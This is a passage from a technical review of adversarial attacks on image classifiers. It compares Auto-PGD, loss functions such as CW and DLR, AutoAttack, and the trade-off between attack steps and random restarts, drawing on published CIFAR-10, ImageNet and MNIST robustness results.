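After halving the step size, Auto-PGD resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. It also uses mild momentum, adding three-quarters of the new move to a quarter of the previous one.

Even without momentum, halving the step size can break a cycle. The trapped run from (0.2, 0.1) still cycles at $\alpha$ = 0.125, between (0.45, 0.35) and (0.325, 0.225). At $\alpha$ = 0.0625, it goes from (0.325, 0.225) to (0.3875, 0.2875), whose coordinates are on opposite sides of 1/3, and from there it climbs to (1, −1).

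Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 defended networks, giving each attack the same number of steps. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but its average gain was small. It reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the most successful fixed version, which used momentum and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$.

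Doldo and colleagues dispute even that advantage and report that plain PGD is often the stronger attack, but their Auto-PGD numbers look doubtful. For one well-known CIFAR-10 network, they report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under PGD. Croce and Hein got 61.74% for the same network with a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD, which should have been a weaker test than Doldo's.

### When cross-entropy has no gradient

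Changing the loss function lowered the average about five times as much as the automatic step size did. Croce and Hein used a fixed step of $\varepsilon/4$ with momentum and found that replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on the margin between scores lowered the average over the 43 networks from 54.84% to 50.42%.

The reason lies in the gradient of cross-entropy. In terms of the scores $z$ and the probabilities $p$, it is

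$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is almost 1 and every other $p_i$ is almost 0, so every term is close to zero. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign still works when the gradient is tiny, but not when the computer rounds it to zero. If the top score leads by 200, the other probabilities are around $10^{-87}$, far below the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format. The computer rounds them to zero, so the gradient becomes exactly zero and the pixel doesn't move. A defender can cause this simple case of gradient masking, even by accident, by multiplying all the scores by a large constant. Doing so doesn't change the classifier's answers or remove its adversarial examples.

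Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered the accuracy only to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. Almost all the gradient entries were exactly zero. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss made ordinary PGD far more effective.

A margin loss works on the scores directly. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong score minus the true one:

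$$\text{CW} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

It is positive exactly when the network is wrong, and its gradient doesn't fade as confidence grows. It does still change with the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score (researchers often call the scores logits):

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

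Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the true class has the 5, CW is −2 and DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 changes CW to −200 and reduces cross-entropy from 0.14 to practically zero, but DLR is still −0.5. On individual networks, CW left up to 21 points more robust accuracy than DLR, and at most 5 points less.

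The choice of loss makes little difference when a network's gradients are reliable. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy on their own CIFAR-10 network under 20 steps with cross-entropy and 46.8% under 30 steps with the CW loss, so the CW attack was slightly weaker. The choice matters much more against defences with damaged gradients. In the most extreme case Croce and Hein found, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with a version of the DLR loss.

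### AutoAttack's four parts

No one gradient attack is reliable on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks with different weaknesses:

| Part | How it searches | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Raises the loss for the true class | One run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Pushes towards one chosen wrong class at a time | 9 classes, 100 steps each |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that crosses into the wrong class | 9 classes, 100 steps each |
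| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the scores | 5,000 trials |

AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks alone compute 1,000 gradients for an image that resists them. The targeted one tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack as a check for gradient masking, because it doesn't use gradients.

Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published networks, with the same settings throughout. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Compared with the strongest single attack on the same network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy up to 89 points higher, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. For Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, the gap was always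 below 12 points. On all nine MNIST networks, Square Attack was at least as strong as any gradient attack in the set.

Given these results, the conjecture that PGD is about as good as any gradient attack seems roughly right for networks trained with plain PGD adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues studied in most detail. It seems wrong as a general statement about attacks that use the cross-entropy gradient. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' released CIFAR-10 network fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%, so PGD was within three points of the stronger result, but the gap was much larger for many other defences.

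AutoAttack remained the usual standard in 2025 and 2026. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it RobustBench's current standard tool. Plain PGD is still common in smaller studies such as Durgule's, which takes the worst result of three restarts.

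Researchers often cut AutoAttack down to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as too weak to matter, uses 40 steps instead of 100, and tests a quarter of the images. Croce and Hein's results suggest that leaving out FAB is usually harmless, since targeted DLR was mostly stronger than FAB, though FAB did better on several CIFAR-10 networks.

Defences that involve randomness are harder to test, because the gradient changes from one pass to the next. For such networks, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and dropped the FAB attack, whose images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness stops them from fooling the network. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". Its examples include defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each image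 before it is classified. Evaluators had overstated the robustness of these defences by computing faulty gradients through the random cleaning process and testing each image only once.

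## How attack success rises with the number of steps

In most published measurements, the first gradient step reduces accuracy the most, and each later step reduces it by less. How quickly the reductions shrink depends on the network, the perturbation budget and the loss function.

### Undefended ImageNet networks

Kurakin and colleagues attacked the undefended Inception v3 with FGSM, with the one-step least-likely-class attack, and with iterated versions of both that take steps of 1/255. The network classified about 78% of clean images correctly, and the table shows its accuracy under attack.

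| Budget ε | Steps when iterated | Least likely class, one step | Least likely class, iterated | True label, one step (FGSM) | True label, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 or 3 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 40.7% | 31.4% |
| 4/255 | 5 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 39.0% | 28.1% |
| 8/255 | 10 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 37.9% | 26.4% |
| 16/255 | 20 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 36.7% | 25.9% |

(The FGSM column comes from a network at an earlier stage of training, with a clean accuracy of 76.8%, so comparisons with that column are rough.)

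At 8/255, nine extra gradient steps lowered accuracy by about 11.5 points when the attacker used the true label and by 25.4 points when the attacker aimed at the least likely class. With only one step, switching from the true label to the least likely class lowered accuracy by about 10.7 points without extra computation. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy about as much as adding nine true-label steps, and accuracy came close to zero only when the attacker both aimed at the least likely class and took the extra steps.

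Kurakin and colleagues don't explain why the iterated true-label attack did so badly, but their top-5 accuracies suggest that it worked very well on most images and hardly at all on the rest. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the true class is among the five highest scores. At 8/255 the iterated true-label attack left a top-1 accuracy of 26.4% and a top-5 accuracy of 30.2%, so almost every image either kept its correct label or lost its true class from the top five. The one-step least-likely-class attack left 27.2% and 55.1%, so many more images had their true class in the top five but not first.

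Label smoothing might explain this. Inception v3 is usually trained with it, which sets the target probability for the true class a little below 1, commonly at 0.9. The loss then rises when the network gives the true class a probability above that target. If an image starts at 0.95, an attack that increases the loss would make the network more confident in the correct label. This could happen in the attacks by Kurakin and colleagues because they use the training cost function, but the paper reports no test of this explanation.

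Later attacks leave fewer than a quarter of the images correctly classified. *Beyond Accuracy* found that AutoAttack reduces nearly all undefended models to below 10% accuracy, and the researchers chose a milder mix of FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack succeeded too often for their purposes. Attacks can also succeed in few steps. When Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, the median number of steps needed to change an image's predicted label was three. Three steps of that size change each pixel value by at most 3/255, so at least half of the images changed label before the attack had used its full budget.

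### A network trained to resist PGD

Mądry and colleagues made the best-known measurements on a defended network, their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, using $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, the cross-entropy loss and PGD steps of 2/255. The last column of the table shows how much each extra gradient added to the attack's success rate.

| Attack | Gradients | Accuracy | Points lost per added gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
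| None | 0 | 87.3% | |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% | 31.2 |
| PGD-7 | 7 | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| PGD-20 | 20 | 45.8% | 0.3 |

The first gradient fooled the network on about 3,120 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The next six added about 100 images each, and the thirteen after that added about 32 each. Part of the gain from 7 to 20 steps may come from the greater distance the attack can cover, since seven steps of 2/255 can't move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Accuracy fell more slowly on MNIST, from 95.6% under FGSM to 93.2% after 40 steps and 91.8% after 100.

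The 45.8% estimate dates from 2017, and stronger attacks have since lowered it. In tests by Chiang and colleagues on the released network, increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps fooled about two more images per added gradient. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44.04%, 1.25 points below the 100-step figure, but used up to 1,900 gradients on each image that stayed correctly classified, plus 5,000 random trials.

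On this network, going from FGSM to PGD-20 removed 18% of the accuracy that FGSM had left. On the undefended Inception v3, at the same budget, iterating the least-likely-class attack removed 93% of what one step had left. (On networks trained against one-step attacks the gap can be wider still.)

### Why the returns diminish

Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss during 20 PGD runs from different random starts on the same image. The loss rose steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps, at a much lower value on the PGD-trained network than on an ordinary one. Durgule also found that, in 20-step runs with a budget of 0.1, the average loss climbed quickly on an undefended network and slowly on adversarially trained ones.

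Average loss is a poor substitute for accuracy, though. Durgule trained one network at a budget of 0.1 and another at 0.2. The two networks had nearly identical loss curves but substantially different robust accuracies at 0.2. An attack succeeds on an image once the predicted label changes, so increasing that image's loss further raises the average loss but not the number of successes.

It is more direct to ask how many steps each image takes. Let $T$ be the step at which the network first misclassifies an image. If the attacker keeps every success, then

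$$\text{accuracy after } k \text{ steps} = \text{clean accuracy} - \text{share of images fooled with } T \le k$$

The curve of accuracy against steps therefore shows the distribution of $T$, the number of steps needed to fool an image. Later steps fool fewer additional images because most values of $T$ are small. Doldo and colleagues measured $T$ on 12 defended networks, running PGD for up to 1,000 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$. Among the images that PGD eventually fooled, the median $T$ was two on one network and three on the other eleven.

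The averages also limit how much late steps can matter. One of the CIFAR-10 networks was correct on 89.69% of clean images and 62.01% after 1,000 steps, a fall of 27.68 points. Its fooled images took 4.77 steps on average. Every image takes at least one step, and one that takes more than 100 exceeds this minimum by at least 100, so

$$\text{share of fooled images with } T > 100 \;\le\; \frac{4.77 - 1}{100} \approx 3.8\%$$

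The last 900 gradient steps lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and probably by less. Doldo and colleagues also compared 500 steps with 1,000 on this network and six other CIFAR networks. The extra 500 steps made no difference on four of the seven networks, and fooled one, eight and nine more images out of 10,000 on the other three.

Many images that resist the attack stop contributing to the rise in success because their attack runs enter a cycle. On four of the CIFAR networks, the median run on a resisting image began to repeat after 33 to 40 steps. The median was 72 to 88 steps on four of the five ImageNet networks and more than 442 on the CIFAR-10 network.

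A flat curve shows that more steps would add little to this attack's success, but a different attack may still succeed more often. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with between 25 and 1,000 steps on four networks. When it was given more steps, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because the attack kept its step size large for longer. PGD with a fixed step size levelled off at a lower loss. Croce and Hein conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. The 1,000-step runs by Doldo and colleagues are consistent with this, since their accuracies differed from RobustBench's by up to 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, all but one were within a point.

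### Small and large budgets

When the perturbation budget is small enough, extra steps barely increase attack success. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss is then often close to linear across the box of allowed perturbations, so FGSM finds nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD.

The two-pixel loss from earlier, $u + v - 3uv$, shows how the gap opens. If each value can change by at most $r$, FGSM always goes to $(r, r)$, for a gain of $2r - 3r^2$. The best alternative raises one value by $r$ and lowers the other by $r$, for a gain of $3r^2$.

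| Budget r | Gain from FGSM | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |

Up to $r$ = 1/3, no attack can beat FGSM. Beyond that the gap grows quickly.

Something similar holds for any smooth loss. Suppose that bending changes the gain by at most $C\varepsilon^2$ anywhere in the box, for some constant $C$. FGSM then gains at least $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| - C\varepsilon^2$, and no attack gains more than $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| + C\varepsilon^2$. The difference is at most $2C\varepsilon^2$. Halving the budget halves the gain that the gradient predicts, but it cuts this limit on the gap to a quarter. (A ReLU network has sharp bends instead of smooth curvature, so for real networks this is only a guide.)

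The Inception v3 figures partly fit this pattern. With the least likely class as the target, the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks was 7.5 points at 2/255, 21.7 at 4/255, 25.4 at 8/255 and 28.8 at 16/255. The number of steps also rose with the budget, however, so the wider gap can't be attributed to the budget alone. With the true label, the gap stayed between 9 and 12 points at every budget. Even 2/255 was too large for the two kinds of attack to have matching success rates on this network.

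The gap in accuracy between FGSM and multi-step attacks also has to be small when the perturbation is very large. It can't exceed the classifier's accuracy under FGSM, which is almost zero at a perturbation size of 128/255.

Measuring accuracy at different budgets with PGD requires a separate run for each budget, so ten budgets at 20 steps each take 200 gradients per image. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) instead searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. It alternates between shrinking the change and adjusting the penalty for leaving the image correctly classified. The accuracy at any budget is then the share of images whose estimated smallest change exceeds that budget.

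### Reaching the same estimate with fewer gradients

AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train, according to *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024). In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that AutoAttack takes about 115 and 177 hours on a single graphics processor for the top two CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench.

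The easiest way to reduce computation is to stop when the attack succeeds. Doldo and colleagues note that the standard PGD code in three widely used libraries doesn't check for success during a run, so it computes 1,000 gradients for an image even if its label changed after three. They added this check to their cycle detection. On eight of their 12 networks, a full 1,000-step estimate then needed an average of 24 to 70 gradients per image. The other four needed 376 to 522, because their runs cycled late or not at all.

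Pan and colleagues changed the search to let the image briefly leave the box, to help it get around a poor local maximum. Their attack picks a likely wrong class and increases the difference between the loss for the true class and the loss for that wrong class. It runs in rounds of 30 steps and halves the step size $\alpha$ after each round. For the first ten steps of a round, the image can leave the box by up to $\alpha$. Later in the round, for one step, the attack pulls every value back to within $\varepsilon - \alpha$ of the original. With a budget of 8/255, the first round allows changes of up to 12/255 and then pulls them back to 4/255. At every step the attack also clips a copy of the image to the true budget and stops if that copy fools the network.

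The table compares this attack with AutoAttack and its four component attacks on one CIFAR-10 WideResNet, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The second column gives the average number of backward passes per image.

| Attack | Backward passes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0 | 74.05% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 378 | 70.36% |
| FAB | 639 | 68.26% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 642 | 67.78% |
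| AutoAttack, all four | 1,322 | 67.73% |
| Constraint relaxation | 62 | 67.55% |

Targeted DLR alone came within five images of the full AutoAttack at about half the gradients. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy stayed 2.6 points above it, so once again the choice of loss counted for a lot. (Square Attack needed 3,873 forward passes instead.)

Constraint relaxation lowered accuracy slightly more than AutoAttack did on 95 of 105 defended networks, and it used about a sixteenth of the backward passes. On the network above, it succeeded on 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. When Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those images with 100 random seeds, it failed on ten of them every time and succeeded only occasionally on the rest.

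Pan and colleagues' own figures suggest that constraint relaxation plays a minor part in these results, although they call it fundamental. Without it, and with all other settings unchanged, accuracy on the three best CIFAR-10 networks rose by only 0.12 to 0.27 points, to about the level measured with AutoAttack. The savings probably come more from trying few wrong classes and stopping early. The count of 62 also looks low. Their settings allow 150 steps per wrong class, and if every resisting image used all 150, the average would be at least 101, so the attack must be stopping early on some images.

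An alternative is to improve the loss function. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) proposes a loss that is less affected by rounding errors, and compares 100-step attacks using it with a RobustBench result that took at least 4,900 iterations.

### How many steps evaluators use

The usual number of steps depends on the purpose. Ten are common when researchers want a quick, repeatable comparison. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, uses PGD-10 to measure how much more robust a network is on its training images than on its test images, and AutoAttack to estimate worst-case accuracy. For plain PGD, Doldo and colleagues cite a long-standing recommendation of at least 1,000 steps. Running 1,000 steps on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images could require 50 million gradients, about as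 many as 40 ordinary passes through the training set.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* justifies its shortened AutoAttack runs by arguing that the attack usually succeeds early on vulnerable images and seldom succeeds later on images that withstand the early steps. Its reported accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's, though its other cuts to AutoAttack may explain some of the difference.

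Cutting the number of images can distort the measured accuracy more than cutting the number of steps. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images. At an accuracy near 50%, a random sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, many times the gain Doldo and colleagues got from doubling the steps from 500 to 1,000. This error matters less when researchers compare models on the same images.

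The same work cites a published checklist for evaluating defences, which includes verifying that attacks have converged. One way is to plot accuracy against the number of steps, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) does for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1 to 200 steps. Accuracy should fall as steps are added and then level off. It should also fall as the budget grows, and gradient attacks should lower it more than Square Attack does. Comparing attacks matters because a network with masked gradients can produce a flat curve from the first step, when the attack has barely changed the image.

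## More steps or more random restarts for the same number of gradients

An attacker limited to 100 gradients per image can run PGD once for 100 steps, run it ten times for ten steps each, or take a single step from each of 100 random starts. The steps within a run must be computed in order, because each gradient is computed at the image that the previous step produced. Separate runs are independent, and the attacker keeps any result that fools the network. A graphics processor can work on many runs at once, so using more restarts with fewer steps each can take less time for the same number of gradients.

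If one run from a random start fools the network on a given image with probability $p$, then the chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ = 0.1, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 65% with ten runs and 99% with 44. If $p$ = 0, more runs don't help. The formula applies to each image separately, so using the average $p$ of a whole test set gives the wrong answer. Suppose a run always succeeds on half of the images and never on the other half. The average $p$ is 0.5, so the formula gives a 99.9% success rate after ten runs, but the true rate is still 50%. Whenever $p$ differs between images, using the average overestimates how much restarts help.

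### Steps and restarts on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues varied both the number of steps and the number of restarts in attacks on their PGD-trained MNIST network, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.3. The gradient counts below are the number of steps multiplied by the number of runs.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
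| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

A single 40-step run fooled the network on about 5.7% of the digits it had classified correctly. If $p$, the chance that one run fools the network on a given digit, were 0.057 for every digit, 20 runs would have left an accuracy of about 31%. Accuracy was actually 90.4%, so $p$ must be close to zero for the vast majority of digits.

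No two rows of the table use the same number of gradients, so it doesn't show whether more steps or more restarts are the better use of them. Adding 60 steps to one 40-step run fooled the network on 140 more digits in 10,000, or 2.3 per added gradient. Adding 19 more 40-step runs instead fooled it on 280 more, or 0.4 per added gradient. The higher rate for steps doesn't settle the question, because each method's returns diminish and the 19 runs used over twelve times as many extra gradients. A 40-step run with steps of 0.01 is also too short to cross the box, which gives the longer run another advantage. The fair comparison for 20 runs of 40 steps would be one run of 800 steps, which the table doesn't include. Restarts do still find adversarial examples that a 100-step run misses, on 250 digits in 10,000.

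Chiang and colleagues attacked a released MNIST network and found that increasing a single run from 100 to 500 steps lowered accuracy only from 92.52% to 91.91%. That is a much smaller drop than Mądry and colleagues got from restarts. The two papers' figures for 100 steps differ by 0.7 points, so the networks or settings weren't identical. Still, repeating a run seems to work better than extending it on MNIST.

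The same paper's CIFAR-10 results are nearly the opposite. Ten 20-step runs, using 200 gradients in total, left 45.21% accuracy. A single 100-step run used half as many gradients and left 45.29%, a difference of eight images in 10,000. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, quote the same 45.21% from a public leaderboard. Chiang and colleagues may have taken the figure from there, in which case the two attacks may not have used the same settings.

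Gowal and colleagues call the trade-off between steps and restarts "unclear" when computation is limited. They suggest tuning the attack with a single run and then adding as many restarts as computation allows. Their results show that the extra restarts can add little. With well-tuned PGD on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, ten runs of 20 steps reduced accuracy to 45.18%, and 180 runs of 1,000 steps reduced it to 44.51%. The second attack used 900 times as many gradients and fooled the network on 67 more images.

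### Peaks of nearly equal height

Restarts may add so little because different runs reach local maxima that are far apart but have nearly equal loss. Mądry and colleagues found this with 100,000 restarts, using five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacking both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network. The changes that different runs made to an image were nearly at right angles to one another, yet none of the final losses was an outlier.

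Suppose the network gives a wrong answer once the loss passes some threshold. This is roughly true, although the exact threshold depends on how the network spreads its probability over the wrong classes. Restarts then matter only for images with some peaks above the threshold and some below it. If all of an image's peaks lie above the threshold, the first run succeeds, and if they all lie below it, even 100,000 runs fail. The narrower the range of losses, the fewer images have peaks on both sides.

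Each additional run also raises the best loss by less on average. If the final losses followed a bell curve, the best of 20 runs would be on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 runs 3.2. That increase takes fifty times as many gradients, and it is small when the standard deviation is small.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist. If 100,000 independent runs never reached such a peak, the chance of reaching it in any one run is probably below 3 in 100,000, so adding random restarts would be an impractical way to find it. But the experiment covered only ten images, and in the MNIST table a few per cent of digits do have peaks on both sides of the threshold.

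During adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several restarts per image. Training passes over each image many times, and every pass starts the attack from a new random point anyway.

### Ten pairs of pixels at once

The two-pixel loss $u + v - 3uv$ makes it possible to compare the two methods exactly. Count a run as successful if it ends with a loss above 2, where the maximum is 3. One full-size step from a random start succeeds only if it moves the two values in opposite directions, which happens when one starts above 1/3 and the other below. Each value starts above 1/3 with probability 1/3, so the chance of success is

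$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$$

For a single pair, restarts work well, and at least one of four one-step runs succeeds about 90% of the time. Suppose instead that an image has ten such pairs that don't affect one another, and the network misclassifies it only if all ten losses exceed 2. One step from a random start then succeeds with probability $(4/9)^{10}$, about 1 in 3,300, so it takes around 2,300 restarts for a 50% chance of at least one success. A run that gets only nine pairs right fails, and the next run starts all ten from scratch.

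A multi-step run can increase the loss on all ten pairs at once, because each gradient has an entry for every pixel value. Pairs that have already reached a high loss stay there while the others improve. But a pair can stall by ending in a cycle. With steps of 0.25, this happens from about 12% of a pair's random starts, so all ten pairs avoid it with a probability of only 28%. If none of them stalls, ten steps are enough. The table gives the chance of success for four ways of using 100 gradients, with step sizes in units of $\varepsilon$.

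| Use of 100 gradients | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100 runs of one full-size step | 3% |
| One run of 100 steps of 0.25 | 28% |
| One run of 100 steps of 0.025 | 88% |
| Ten runs of ten steps of 0.25 | 96% |

Sequential steps let the attacker coordinate many values, and restarts give it another chance when a run stalls, so the best of these four options uses both. PGD stalls far more often on some defended networks than it does here. This example is simplified. In a real network the pixels do affect one another, and the attack can succeed without getting every group of pixels right, because a large gain from one group can make up for a loss from another. One-step runs would therefore do better on a real network than in this example.

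### One run for each wrong class

Restarts are more useful when the runs differ in more than their starting points. Gowal and colleagues proposed an attack called MultiTargeted, in which each run aims at a different wrong class $t$ by increasing

$$z_t - z_y$$

the score for that class minus the score for the true one. An ordinary run with the margin loss instead pursues whichever wrong class has the highest score at the moment.

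They explain the advantage with an example that has one pixel and three classes. For illustration, let the pixel change by $\delta$, between −1 and 1 in units of $\varepsilon$. Let the score for wrong class B minus the true score be $-1 + 0.8\delta$, and let the same difference for wrong class C be $-1 - 1.2\delta$. The network makes a mistake when either difference is positive. Within the allowed range, the difference for B is at most −0.2, at $\delta$ = 1, so it never causes a mistake, but the difference for C reaches +0.2 at $\delta$ = −1.

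The margin loss is the larger of the two differences, so it is V-shaped, with its lowest point at $\delta$ = 0. A run that starts on the left climbs towards C and succeeds, while one that starts on the right climbs towards B and fails, however many steps it takes. With $p$ = 0.5, at least one of two random restarts succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - 0.5)^2$ = 75%. MultiTargeted always succeeds in two runs, because the run aimed at C moves left from any starting point.

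In a more extreme version of the example, two random restarts succeed only 25% of the time. That means $p$ is about 0.13, so 90% success would take about 16 random restarts, while MultiTargeted still needs only two.

Gowal and colleagues proved that for any linear classifier with $C$ classes, $C - 1$ runs, one for each wrong class, are enough to find the best attack. The margin loss can have several peaks even on a linear classifier, because it takes the largest of several linear functions, but the difference between any two scores has only one peak. The researchers also tested a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example, and on 92.39% of those where only one wrong class was reachable. Each run on a linear classifier needs only one full-size step from the clean image, so nine parallel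 gradients would solve a ten-class problem exactly, and further steps would not improve the attack.

Real networks aren't linear, so Gowal and colleagues compared the two attacks using the same number of gradients for each. The table shows the robust accuracy of three networks under each attack. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Network | Gradients per image | Ordinary PGD, tuned | MultiTargeted |
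|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 1.8 million | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

MultiTargeted was stronger on CIFAR-10 and slightly weaker on MNIST. The differences are small, at most 63 images in 10,000, but on CIFAR-10 additional random restarts hardly helped, and Gowal and colleagues report that one run per wrong class did better than hundreds of ordinary restarts. For some images, $p$ is presumably so low that random starts almost never lead towards the right target class.

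They attribute the difference between the datasets to linearity, which they measured by checking how much the gradient of every score varied across 100 random points near each of ten test images. On the CIFAR-10 networks the gradients stayed close to a few directions, so the networks were nearly linear inside the box. The MNIST network was much less linear and had poor local peaks even when the attack aimed at the right class. Random restarts can help to avoid those peaks. MultiTargeted did better on a smaller, more linear MNIST network, as expected if linearity explains the difference.

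Croce and Hein saw the same split between datasets when they used the DLR loss to compare five random restarts of Auto-PGD with nine runs aimed at different classes. Each run had 100 steps, so the targeted runs took 900 gradients and the random restarts took 500. The targeted runs gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in one case by 12.48 points. On MNIST, the random restarts did better on six of nine networks despite using fewer gradients.

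The choice can also change which defence looks better. Gowal and colleagues attacked two ImageNet networks of the same basic design, one of which had extra blocks meant to remove noise. The denoising network looked more robust under ordinary PGD with many restarts, but the two looked about equally robust under MultiTargeted with the same number of gradients.

### Starting points with different scores

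Different random starts have almost the same effect on the network because most of the small shifts in a score cancel, as with random noise in the linear example. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) measured this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. With ten random starts for each of 100 images, the average distance between the resulting sets of scores was 0.38. Two ordinary PGD steps from each start raised it only to 0.43.

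Their remedy is to spend the first two gradients of each run on making the scores differ. The attacker draws a random weight $w_j$ between −1 and 1 for each class and takes two steps of size $\varepsilon$ that increase

$$\sum_j w_j z_j$$

and then continues with PGD as usual. Each run draws new weights, so each pushes the scores in a different direction. The average distance between the scores rose to 6.41.

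Tashiro and colleagues gave every attack 20 runs, and removed two PGD steps from each run that used their new starts to keep the number of gradients the same. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, at 400 gradients per image, accuracy fell from 46.06% with ordinary random starts to 44.45% with the new ones. It fell from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network, and only from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST.

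The first run was sometimes worse than an ordinary one, since a random direction in the scores can lead towards a poor peak. The new starts help over several runs, when at least one direction is likely to be useful. This fits the formula, because varied starts can lower $p$ on images that were easy to attack, where it was already high, and raise it above zero on images where ordinary restarts had almost no chance of succeeding.

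A tuned version with 20 runs of 150 steps, or 3,000 gradients, left 44.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That matches the best MultiTargeted result, 44.03%, with about a sixtieth of the gradients. The better starts don't explain all of the improvement, because the tuned version also shrinks its step size from 8/255 to 0.08/255 during the run. But even the untuned version, with 400 gradients, did slightly better than ordinary PGD with 180,000 gradients in Gowal and colleagues' comparison.

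An attacker can also vary the search within a single run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches the loss function partway through, which keeps the progress made under the first loss that a restart would discard. Combining cross-entropy with the CW or the DLR loss always gave a stronger attack than either loss alone, and lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points with CW and 1.39 with DLR.

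### Comparisons at a fixed budget

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tested FAB, the part of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest successful change, with 10 and 100 random restarts. Average robust accuracy over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at five budgets each, fell from 46.18% with 10 restarts to 45.47% with 100. PGD with 100 restarts lowered it to 46.07%, about the same as FAB with only 10. PGD got 1.5 times as many steps to equalize the computation per run, because a FAB step takes three passes through the network and a PGD step takes two.

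FAB's later restarts make some use of earlier ones, because once FAB has found an adversarial example, it starts the next run at half that example's distance from the clean image. Restarts also helped more when the budget capped the sum of all pixel changes instead of each change separately. In that setting, the additional 90 restarts lowered average accuracy from 33.26% to 29.46%.

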